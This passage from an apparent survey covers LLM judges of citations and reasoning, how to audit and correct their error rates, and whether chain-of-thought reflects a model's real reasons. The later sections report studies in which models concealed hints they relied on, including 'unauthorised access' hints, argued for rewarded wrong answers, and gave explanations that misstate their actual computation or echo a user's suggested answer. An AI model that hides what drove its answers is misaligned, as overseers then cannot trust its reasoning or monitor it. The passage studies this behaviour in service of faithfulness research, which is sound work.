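| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8 | 73.2 | 13.1 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 | 77.9 | 11.9 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 67.7 | 11.0 | 13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 51.5 | 4.1 | 5.1 |

Verma concludes that the stricter prompt makes models more sceptical in general but not more selective. This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rejected three times as many valid citations as before. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, because the share of wrong pages it caught rose by 15 points, while the share of valid citations it rejected rose by only 1 point. Opus still missed nearly half of the wrong pages.

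### Rejecting good evidence

Judges can also be too strict. For *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a long report on 25 topics, from calculus to beekeeping, and altered about 60 percent of its cited claims. One altered claim describes the Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a textbook that is relevant but contradicts the claim by defining the series as an infinite sum.

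Eight judge models rated each of 624 pairs of claims and sources for relevance and for support. To establish the correct verdicts, six models gave their own, then a person reviewed all 1,248 decisions and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. By the final verdicts, 79 percent of the sources were relevant, but only 18 percent supported the claim. About 40 percent of the claims were unaltered, so many of those must also have cited pages that did not support them.

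The judges' F1 scores for support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences between models were within the margin of error. The judges rejected about 86 percent of the claims with the subtlest alterations and nearly all of those that reversed the truth. But they also rejected 18 to 47 percent of the pairs in which the source did support the claim.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for support and GPT-5-mini scored highest for relevance. Both models had helped propose the correct verdicts, which may have given them an advantage. On the disputed support decisions, GPT-5.4-mini had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest judge, but cost predicted accuracy poorly.

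Part of the difference between these results and Verma's is probably due to the prompts. Under Verma's basic prompt, judges could accept implicit support from a page, whereas Leung and colleagues told judges to look for the specific facts, numbers and dates. The errors also differed. Changing a fact often creates a visible conflict with the source, while changing a page number usually gives the judge a page with no information about the point.

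The relevance prompt partly repeated the question about support, because it also asked whether the source provided supporting information. The models that proposed the verdicts disagreed most often about sources that were on the right topic but conflicted with the claim. A judge needs separate definitions of relevance and support, or its verdicts on one will depend on the other.

Goo and colleagues measured how much a judge's strictness can affect the result. Five automatic judges checked the same cited scientific answers, and the share of citations they called unsupported ranged from about 3 to about 18 percent. On SciFact, where people had labelled the evidence, the most lenient judge accepted 90 percent of the supporting passages and rejected 54 percent of the non-supporting ones. The strictest rejected 97 percent of the non-supporting passages but accepted only 25 percent of the supporting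 ones, so many of the citations it called unsupported were probably good.

The judges differed in which citations they rejected, not just in how strict they were. Goo and colleagues compared three of the judges' verdicts on 300 cited sentences. When one judge called citations unsupported, another accepted between 60 and 80 percent of them. A figure for unsupported citations therefore means little without the name of the judge, its prompt and its results on human-labelled examples.

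### Whether the evidence is enough

These studies all test individual claims, but a label may depend on many pieces of evidence at once. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) asked a legal expert to judge support and sufficiency separately in cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Two automatic methods, MaRC and ISR, extracted fragments of the case text that affected a classifier's prediction of whether the court found a violation.

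For ten cases, the expert saw only the fragments and judged whether together they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one. Nine of the ten sets from ISR failed both tests, as did seven of the ten from MaRC. Many fragments, such as "stated that, based", were unreadable. A second legal expert had selected passages from the same cases, often whole paragraphs, and these were far more sufficient.

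Classifier researchers also use "sufficiency" to mean how well a model keeps its confidence in a prediction when it sees only the selected text. On this measure, MaRC scored 0.61, against 0.25 for random selection. Sufficiency in this sense bears on what drove the output, so the same kind of fragment can be fairly sufficient for a classifier but useless to a lawyer judging whether the evidence supports the label.

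Three language models also judged the 30 sets of passages. Llama 3.1 70B agreed most with the expert, with a kappa of 0.40 for sufficiency and 0.29 for support. With so few cases, the true value for sufficiency could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.71. All three were open models from 2024, and the passages were broken fragments, quite unlike the quotes a language model would choose, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current model would judge such quotes. The most useful part of the study is its procedure, in which the expert had to decide from the selected passages alone.

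### When the evidence is false

Evidence can be false and still support a label. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested how tampering with the evidence affects labels and explanations. The test used 190 claims in each of four languages, and most of the claims were false. The evidence for each claim was a fact-checking article without the sentences that gave away the verdict. Shah then deleted random sentences, deleted the sentences most similar to the claim, replaced sentences with unrelated ones, or altered details in the sentences most similar to the claim.

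Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, labelled the claims and explained their labels. Altered details did the most harm. In English, Llama's accuracy fell from 80 percent with the original articles to 22 percent when Shah altered 40 percent of the targeted sentences, and to 17 percent with 70 percent altered. DeepSeek R1 scored the explanations out of 25, and the average score fell only from 19 to 15.5.

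Shah suggests that automatic judges may underestimate the damage to the models' reasoning. The scoring method explains part of the gap between the drop in scores and the drop in accuracy. The judges rated five qualities from 1 to 5, and three of these were political, sociocultural and linguistic bias, which altering the evidence is unlikely to affect. The scores for logic and use of evidence fell the most. Since the lowest possible total is 5, the drop from 19 to 15.5 is a quarter of the largest possible drop, while accuracy lost almost four-fifths of its original value.

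Shah, a human rater, scored a small sample without seeing the judges' scores. For the 15 English claims, Shah's average fell from 17.7 to 13.3, while DeepSeek R1's fell from 19.3 to 15.8 and GPT-4.1's from 18.8 to 14.7. The judges' scores were slightly higher, but Shah's scores also showed that the explanations had declined much less than the labels.

Much of the remaining gap may come from models reasoning well from false evidence. Suppose someone changes a sentence about a bridge from "Buses and lorries began crossing it that August" to "Schoolchildren began crossing it that August". A model that reads the altered text carefully will probably conclude that the bridge carried only people on foot and label the original claim "supported". The label is wrong because the real bridge carried buses, but the model's conclusion is reasonable given the altered text. Shah's judges were told to assess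 how well the model used the evidence provided, without checking the claim against outside knowledge, so they should give this explanation a high score.

The accuracy figures count only "refuted" as correct, however much the evidence has changed. If the decisive sentences are missing, "not enough evidence" is the right answer given what remains, but it counts as an error. A model that ignored the articles and always answered "refuted" would have perfect accuracy. Some of the fall in accuracy is therefore a sign that the models were using the evidence. Nobody relabelled the claims to fit the damaged articles, so the size of that share is unknown.

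Support therefore shows only that the label is reasonable if the evidence is true and complete enough, not that the label is correct. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where an outdated guideline can fully support bad advice and a poorly quoted claim can still be right. Goo and colleagues found almost no agreement (a kappa of 0.02) between their judge's support verdicts and the correct yes-or-no conclusions of medical studies, as they expected, because the judge checks only support.

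An investigator who uses altered evidence should give each item two correct labels, one based on the real world and one based on the text the model received. Scoring the model against the text-based label measures how well it reads its evidence, while scoring it against the real-world label measures how often false evidence misleads it. Only checking the sources themselves can prevent the model from being misled.

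## How often the judge model errs, and how to correct for it

A judge model can pass a bad justification, and so miss a correct answer reached for the wrong reason, or it can fail a good justification and wrongly count the answer as lucky. These errors rarely cancel out, because features such as a justification's length or its author's name can push many verdicts in the same direction. Anyone who reports how often a model is right for the wrong reason therefore needs to know how often the judge makes each error.

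### Finding a planted error

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested whether judges notice a broken step in otherwise sound reasoning. It used 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model then rewrote one middle step of each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed, for instance by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

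Three judges did two tasks. In the first, they saw the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the second, they saw the whole solution and had to identify the faulty step or report that there was none. The judges also saw the unaltered versions, to measure how often they raised false alarms. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Judge | Single step: errors caught | Single step: false alarms | Whole solution: error reported | Whole solution: right step identified | Whole solution: false alarms |
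|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 89.3 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 88.4 | 55.8 | 49.3 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 94.2 | 68.0 | 40.4 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors in single steps, but partly because it rejected so many steps, including nearly a third of the correct ones. When judges checked whole solutions, false alarms were so common that a reported error was weak evidence of a real one. If 100 of 1,000 solutions contained an error, o4-mini would, at these rates, flag 94 of them and also 364 of the 900 correct solutions, so only about one flag in five would be right. This is a good reason to split a justification into single statements before giving it to a judge.

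The judges may do worse on ordinary prose. The altered steps that o4-mini missed had less mathematical notation than the ones it caught. It caught 93 to 95 percent of the errors made by changing only a number or an operator, but 81 percent of those made by rewording the step more heavily, though there were only 37 of these. When it wrongly accepted a step, its explanation tended to include the claim that the step "directly follows".

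### Noticing what is missing

Judges seem to be worse at noticing gaps. Mittal and Arike also deleted between 10 and 70 percent of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate each solution's completeness from 0 to 4. With 70 percent of those steps gone, the judges' average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave the same solutions an average of 2.2 when it could see which steps were missing.

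That lower figure is only a rough standard, since it comes from a model, and a reader can easily fill in some of the deleted steps. But the judges' ratings also correlated poorly with it (0.33 or less at every level of deletion).

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, found a similar weakness in a stronger judge. They gave seven judges pairs of answers, one of which contained a planted flaw, and asked which answer was better. On 245 questions that at least one judge had got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest accuracy, at 89.7 percent, but it chose correctly only 59.2 percent of the time when the flaw was an omission. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was less accurate overall, at 80.5 percent, but more accurate on omissions, at 70.5 percent.

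A judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will apply a rule about missing content. The rule Lu and colleagues gave their judge was partly about missing content, because a reason that left out an essential causal link counted as a mismatch.

### When the label is right

A correct label might make a judge less critical of the accompanying reason. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports a relevant experiment on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered questions correctly but, as instructed, gave wrong explanations. The same model then judged, in a new prompt, whether the answer was right and the reasoning wrong. The models recognised this combination 79 percent of the time. When both the answer and the explanation were deliberately wrong, they recognised that 90 percent of the time.

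The 11-point gap is what one would expect if wrong answers, unlike right ones, alert a judge to bad reasoning. But each model was judging its own text, and a model told to explain a correct answer badly may explain it well by accident, so some of the failures may have come from the writing rather than the judging. GPT-5 recognised only 47 percent of its wrong explanations while GPT-4o recognised all of its own, and GPT-4o seems unlikely to be that much better a judge. The expected reply was also always "yes", which raises the score of any model that tends to agree.

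The models recognised only 46 percent of the explanations they had deliberately left incomplete. This fits the results on missing steps, but some of those explanations may have been complete. The example in the prompt asks which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and its "incomplete" explanation is that only 11 isn't divisible by 2 or 3. This arguably settles the question, because it rules out the other three numbers.

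As in the support check, a simple precaution is to leave the model's label out of the judge's prompt, since comparing two reasons doesn't require it.

### Reasoning that persuades the judge

The investigator can't hide the justification itself from the judge, and a well-written one can persuade the judge to accept a false answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges mark short answers to factual questions as correct or not. The judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with the chain of thought that led to it. The table shows the percentage of answers that four of the judges marked correct.

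| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers alone | With its reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers alone | With its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 88.0 | 46.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 | 41.2 | 52.8 | 91.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8 | 35.4 | 46.0 | 95.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 18.8 | 48.8 | 69.8 |
| *Actually correct* | 23.2 | 23.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |

Reasoning from Qwen3-8B, a small model, misled the small judge but helped some of the stronger ones. Adding the reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement with the true answers from 75.8 to 84.0 percent, because the judge found mistakes in it. Reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1 made all four judges more lenient. GPT-4o accepted about 17 percent of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers without the reasoning and about 87 percent with it.

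The judges had to give their verdicts immediately, so a judge that reasons first may be harder to persuade. They were also marking answers rather than justifications, and the experiment tested whether showing them reasoning mattered, not whether its length did. Still, a judge of justifications always reads the persuasive text, and these judges did worst when they read it.

Judges can also reject an answer because of irrelevant flaws in the text. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. With GPT-4o as the judge, the pass rate fell from 48.6 to 18.4 percent, although the answers were the same. When the statements came at the end, it fell only to 39.2 percent. Making one of the opening statements false lowered the rate further, to 13.4 percent, so adding irrelevant statements affected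 GPT-4o's judgments more than making one of them false did.

### Source labels, length and tone

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether judges react to information about who wrote a text. The judges, five small open models including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, compared two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was better. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older summarising program, swapped the labels, or removed them.

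They compared three procedures for judging summaries. In the basic one, the judge gives a verdict and then explains it. In the second, the judge considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them. It then scores the summaries using only those notes, without changing the notes, and the scores determine the verdict.

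In one test, the judge gave a verdict with the labels swapped and then learned the original labels. In another, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, and in a third they gave one summary a more confident tone. The ranges in the table cover the five judges.

| Procedure | Verdicts changed after label correction | Shift towards padded summary | Shift towards confident summary |
|---|---|---|---|
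| Verdict, then explanation | 76–85% | 4–11 points | 4–11 points |
| Criteria, then verdict | 76–82% | 9–14 points | 8–14 points |
| Evidence, then scores, then verdict | 5–22% | 0–2 points | 0–2 points |

Listing criteria made the judges more sensitive to length and tone, perhaps because padding can look like completeness and confidence can look like fluency. Putting the evidence first nearly removed both effects.

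The result on source labels is harder to interpret. Swapping the labels alone hardly moved the basic procedure's verdicts towards the summary the labels favoured. The large changes came after the correction, and some judges may have changed their verdicts only because they were asked again. A control that repeated the question with the same labels would show how much of the effect comes from being asked again.

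The evidence-first procedure also produced ties in 82 to 94 percent of cases without labels, while the basic one almost never did. A judge that can declare a tie may be less likely to switch sides, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the criteria procedure also produced ties in 71 to 84 percent of cases and its verdicts still changed. The evidence for the remedy is promising but limited, because the study has no confidence intervals and covers only summaries.

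Sensitivity to length also varies greatly between judges. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* padded the flawed answer to about twice its length and counted how often a judge chose correctly both before and after. On the 245 hard questions, the best and worst judges differed by 74 points.

### Related models and shared errors

A judge may also be too generous to models that resemble it. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues studied this in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), using 18 models from six families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They first measured how often each pair of models made the same mistakes on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in biology and psychology.

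Two models will often fail the same hard questions even if they have nothing in common, so the measure compares their joint failures with what the difficulty of each question predicts:

shared-error index = average over questions of easiness × (J − p₁p₂)

Here J is 1 if both models get the question wrong and 0 otherwise, and p₁ and p₂ are the two models' chances of failing a question that hard. If each model fails an easy question 10 percent of the time, independent errors would coincide 1 percent of the time. A second measure is how often the two models choose the same wrong option when they both fail.

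Three judges (GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B) then marked the models' answers to 1,000 questions on law and business. The researchers calculated what fraction of the answers that a judge passed were correct. This fraction tended to be lower for models that shared more errors with the judge, with a rank correlation of 0.51 for the first measure and 0.52 for the second. On mathematics problems, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46.

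This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that judges favour models from their own family. A weak model gives more wrong answers, so the judge has more chances to pass one by mistake. This lowers the share of passed answers that are correct, even if the judge treats every model alike. Family is also an imperfect guide to which models share errors. The Llama models made very similar errors, but GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also had more errors in common than expected by chance.

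Tu and colleagues found little sign that a model grades its own work more leniently. Qwen3-8B passed 61.4 percent of its answers when it graded each one immediately after writing it, and 61.7 percent when it acted as a separate judge that saw the same reasoning. The larger Qwen3-14B passed 62.6 percent. All of these judges are Qwen models, so the comparison can't rule out that they favor answers from their own family.

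Shared errors also limit what an investigator can learn from asking several judges. Suppose three judges each pass 10 percent of bad justifications. If their errors are independent, only 0.1 percent will get past all three, so a unanimous verdict is strong evidence. If the judges all make the same mistakes, 10 percent will get past all three, and the second and third judges add nothing.

Agreement among judge models is weak evidence when they come from the same family, when earlier tests show that they fail on the same items, or when the justification is persuasive enough to mislead all of them. When shown DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning, GPT-4o, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1 each marked more than 90 percent of answers correct, although fewer than half were.

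A judge's agreement with itself doesn't guarantee that it is right, either. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models whose judgements were more consistent with their own earlier output also repeated more of a set of known clinical mistakes. This pattern held across models, but not across topics within a single model.

Combining judges with different weaknesses can catch more errors. In *C2-Faith*, all three judges caught 80 percent of the planted single-step errors, and Mittal and Arike estimate that a combination could catch over 98 percent. But rejecting any step that at least one judge rejects also adds up their false alarms, so the combined false-alarm rate would be at least 29.6 percent, which is DeepSeek-V3.1's rate alone.

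Kuai and colleagues tried giving less weight to judges that share errors with each other or with the model under test. On 500 questions, a simple majority vote of three judges was right 84.7 percent of the time, and the weighted vote was right 88.2 percent of the time. Weighting the judges by their accuracy alone gave 88.1 percent, which accounts for nearly all the improvement.

### Auditing a judge

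Adding more judges can't reveal an error that all of them share, so people need to check a sample of the verdicts. The sample should include justifications that the judge passed as well as ones it failed. If people check only the failures, they will miss any bad reasons that the judge passed, so their corrections can only lower the reported rate of wrong reasons.

At least two experts should label each item independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or which model wrote the justification. Otherwise they may defer to the judge. They can then discuss their disagreements and settle on a final label.

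The investigator can then calculate Cohen's kappa between the judge and the experts:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose experts approve 95 percent of the justifications and a judge approves all of them. The two agree 95 percent of the time, but they would agree that often by chance, so kappa is 0. The kappa between the experts also matters, because we can hardly expect a judge to match experts who disagree with each other.

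Lu and colleagues audited 200 of GPT-5's "match" verdicts and 200 of its "mismatch" verdicts. They labelled 40 of the items together to agree on guidelines, then labelled the other 360 independently, with a kappa of 0.85. They report that GPT-5's error rate was 9 percent on "mismatch" and 1.5 percent on "match". If these are shares of the two samples, the experts overturned 18 "mismatch" verdicts and 3 "match" verdicts:

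| GPT-5's verdict | Experts: mismatch | Experts: match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 182 | 18 | 200 |
| Match | 3 | 197 | 200 |

The judge and the experts agreed on 379 of 400 items, or 94.75 percent. Chance agreement is 50 percent because the judge accepted half the reasons and rejected half, so kappa is (0.9475 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.90. That is high, but kappa does not show the direction of the errors. In this sample the judge, GPT-5, rejected good reasons six times as often as it accepted bad ones, so the rate of wrong reasons it reports is probably too high.

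### Correcting the 30.3 percent

Lu and colleagues do not adjust their figure of 30.3 percent for GPT-5's errors, so the corrections below are this reference's own calculations.

The right formula depends on what the error rates are shares of. Let m be the share of reasons that the judge calls a mismatch. If experts overturn a share a of the "mismatch" verdicts and a share b of the "match" verdicts, then:

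true share of wrong reasons = m × (1 − a) + (1 − m) × b

The first part keeps the "mismatch" verdicts that the experts upheld, and the second adds the wrong reasons that the judge had passed.

An error rate can also be a share of the reasons that are truly wrong or truly right. Suppose the judge passes a share c of all wrong reasons and fails a share d of all correct ones. If t is the true share of wrong reasons, the judge will report m = t × (1 − c) + (1 − t) × d. Solving for t gives:

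true share of wrong reasons = (m − d) ÷ (1 − c − d)

The two readings of Lu and colleagues' figures move the result in opposite directions.

| Meaning of 9% and 1.5% | Calculation | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the judge's "mismatch" and "match" verdicts that experts overturned | 0.303 × 0.91 + 0.697 × 0.015 | 28.6% |
| Shares of truly wrong reasons passed and truly correct reasons failed | (0.303 − 0.015) ÷ (1 − 0.09 − 0.015) | 32.2% |

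The paper's description supports the 28.6 percent figure. The researchers sampled 200 items for each of the judge's verdicts, and 9 and 1.5 percent of 200 are exactly 18 and 3. On the other reading, the rates would be shares of the experts' totals, 185 and 215.

The formulas agree when the right error rates are used in each. Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, GPT-5 called the reasons for 725 a mismatch and those for 1,669 a match. Overturning 9 percent of the mismatches and 1.5 percent of the matches leaves about 685 wrong reasons. GPT-5 had called 25 of these a match, or 3.7 percent, and had called 65 of the 1,709 correct reasons a mismatch, or 3.8 percent. Using these two rates in the second formula gives 28.6 percent again.

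The first formula suits an audit of the same verdicts that produced the reported figure. The second suits a judge whose error rates come from a separate test with known answers, such as planted errors. If o4-mini flags 30 percent of the single steps in a new set of solutions, its error rates from *C2-Faith* give a corrected share of (0.30 − 0.104) ÷ (1 − 0.08 − 0.104), or 24 percent. If it instead flagged 30 percent of whole solutions, its false-alarm rate of 40.4 percent would make the corrected share negative, which would mean that the error rates from the test don't apply to the new data.

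A similar doubt affects the 28.6 percent, because the calculation assumes that the audit's error rates hold for correct labels in particular. This is safe for the "match" verdicts, since 1,669 of the 1,714 belonged to correct labels. But only 725 of the 2,846 "mismatch" verdicts did, so a random sample of 200 of them would include about 51 from correct labels and 149 from wrong ones.

The corrected figure would be about 21 percent if all 18 overturned "mismatch" verdicts were among those 51, and about 31 percent if none were. These are extremes, but the range is much wider than the uncertainty from the size of the audit, about 1.7 points either way. An audit of 200 cases drawn only from the 725 would remove most of the doubt about the corrected figure.

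Even a good correction applies only to the total. It doesn't show which of the 725 verdicts are wrong, and it may not hold for each of the ten models separately, since a judge can be more lenient with some than with others. To compare two models, an investigator should audit the judge on each.

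## Why a convincing justification may not be the model's own reason

Even a judge model that made no errors could check only whether a justification is correct and well supported, not whether it gives the real cause of the label.

This gap comes from how developers train language models. A model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, including many explanations written by people. Later training rewards correct answers or responses that people prefer. Both stages are based on the model's output, without comparing its explanations to the internal computation behind the label, so an accurate account of that computation gets no more reward than a plausible one. Researchers can design a reward based on something like this comparison, as Cheah and colleagues did with inserted words, but ordinary training doesn't include one.

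Many explanations will be accurate, because the facts that lead a model to a label are often the obvious ones to mention. But a model that used a shortcut can mention the same facts. Making it reason before it answers doesn't rule this out. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that reasoning can come before an answer without causing it.

### Adding one way and explaining another

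Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude's developer, found a small case of this by looking inside Claude 3.5 Haiku for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built an approximate copy of the model from parts called features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features influenced which others, and test the graph by suppressing features in the original model.

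When asked for 36 + 59 in one word, the model answered 95. The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum as near 92 by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other found that the last digit is 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, so a judge with a textbook as its reference would mark the explanation correct, even though the graph shows a different method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plainer account of the same research, suggests that the two differ because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing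 arithmetic internally.

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying graph for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does, so the model could have a carrying procedure that the tracing method missed. But there is separate evidence that the last-digit features affect the model's output. The model also uses them to predict the year in some journal citations, and replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998. The one-word limit also left the model no room to carry anything in writing before it answered.

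In a second example from the same research, the model wrote its reasoning before its answer. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user remarked in the prompt that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. According to the graph, it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning ended at the new answer. On an easier problem, with a square root that the model could calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

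### Adding a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

Tracing a short prompt takes a few hours of human work, so most of the evidence comes from a cheaper experiment that needs only the model's outputs:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those cases have reasoning that mentions the hint.

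The result is a mention rate:

mention rate = switches whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they attributed an answer to an authority figure, or arranged the answers to worked examples in a positional pattern. The models followed these cues on a set of reasoning tasks but never mentioned them in their explanations.

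Anthropic's April 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering. The hints ranged from fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, to more troubling, such as a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and could see the correct answer. On average, Claude mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had used one, and R1 in 39 percent. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1.

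The reasoning that left out the hint was substantially longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. More training on hard mathematics and coding problems made Claude mention the hint more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another.

The researchers also trained a model in settings where following a wrong hint earned a reward. It learned to follow the hints more than 99 percent of the time, but in most settings it mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2 percent of the time. Instead, it often argued for the wrong answer. For example, a model given a question about what raises cancer risk and a hint pointing to "fish" might write a long case for fish without mentioning the hint.

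The models could answer these multiple-choice questions without much reasoning. Anthropic notes that on harder tasks a model might have to write down what it relies on.

Some of the hints were also correct, which makes a switch harder to interpret, because the model may have solved the problem the second time. *CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter version of the test. Its hints are always wrong, the model must have answered correctly without them, and the questions are open-ended. A model that changes its answer at random will give the hinted answer a third of the time on a question with four options, but almost never on an open-ended one.

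### What newer models mention

Young ran the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions with wrong answers as the hints. The mention rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted it. DeepSeek R1's rate was 74.8 percent, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain some of the difference. The provider may also have updated the model, and the judge may have used a broader definition of a mention.

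The results depend heavily on the judge. Young scored the same reasoning in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, a keyword search counted any mention of the hint, and a panel of three judge models then assessed the reasoning in which the search found nothing. The rates below are percentages.

| Hint | Switches | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
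|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. A keyword search counts "the professor thinks C, but let me check" as a mention whatever the model writes next, while Claude Sonnet 4 might judge that the answer didn't depend on the professor. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues that the mention rate is not an objective property of a model. At the least, the rate means little unless readers know how the judge defines a mention.

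The lowest rate in the table may be low because the hint did not cause some of the switches. This hint, a supposed earlier answer, was the weakest of the five, with switches in only about 11 percent of runs. Young asked each question without a hint only once, so nobody knows how many of those answers would have changed anyway. An accurate justification would not mention a hint that had no effect.

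Young also searched the models' reasoning and final answers separately for hint-related words. These words appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 percent. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but final answers are usually short summaries that leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an investigator who reads only the final answer will miss many hints that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

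Results for the most recent models are mixed. In *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks* (2026), Dhoot tested each of 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 60 questions it could usually answer without a hint. Some hints gave the answer directly. Others required a calculation, such as numbering the alphabet from A = 0 and taking the letter at position (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and the hint points to C.

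With the simple hints, every model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it gave that answer with no hint. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With the hints that required a calculation, the excess was never more than 5 points, and models that followed those hints generally wrote out the calculation. This fits Anthropic's guess about harder tasks and extends Emmons and colleagues' result for Google's Gemini models to other model families. But Dhoot acknowledges that a model may have ignored a difficult hint because it couldn't decode it. Developers of closed models such as GPT-5.5 also usually show only a summary of the reasoning, and the summary may have left out some mentions of the hint.

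How often a model follows hints is separate from how often it fails to mention them. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but failed to mention them at an average rate. GPT-5.5 was only moderately likely to follow hints, but it was the most likely to follow them without mentioning them.

### Answering "No" to a question and its reverse

All of these hints are artificial, so ordinary prompts might not cause the same problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for it without adding anything to the prompt. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", about subjects including places, films and books. They removed ambiguous pairs, so the correct answer was "Yes" for exactly one question in each pair. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning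 before each answer.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "No" in 198 of 200 attempts when asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In the response printed in the paper, the justification was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. By the same argument, the salt flat is south of the river, but the model answered "No" to that question in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, the justification was that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

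The reasoning about hemispheres is correct and would match any reference reason. Only the reversed question gives cause to doubt that this reasoning determined the answer, because the model dropped it so often when it supported "Yes".

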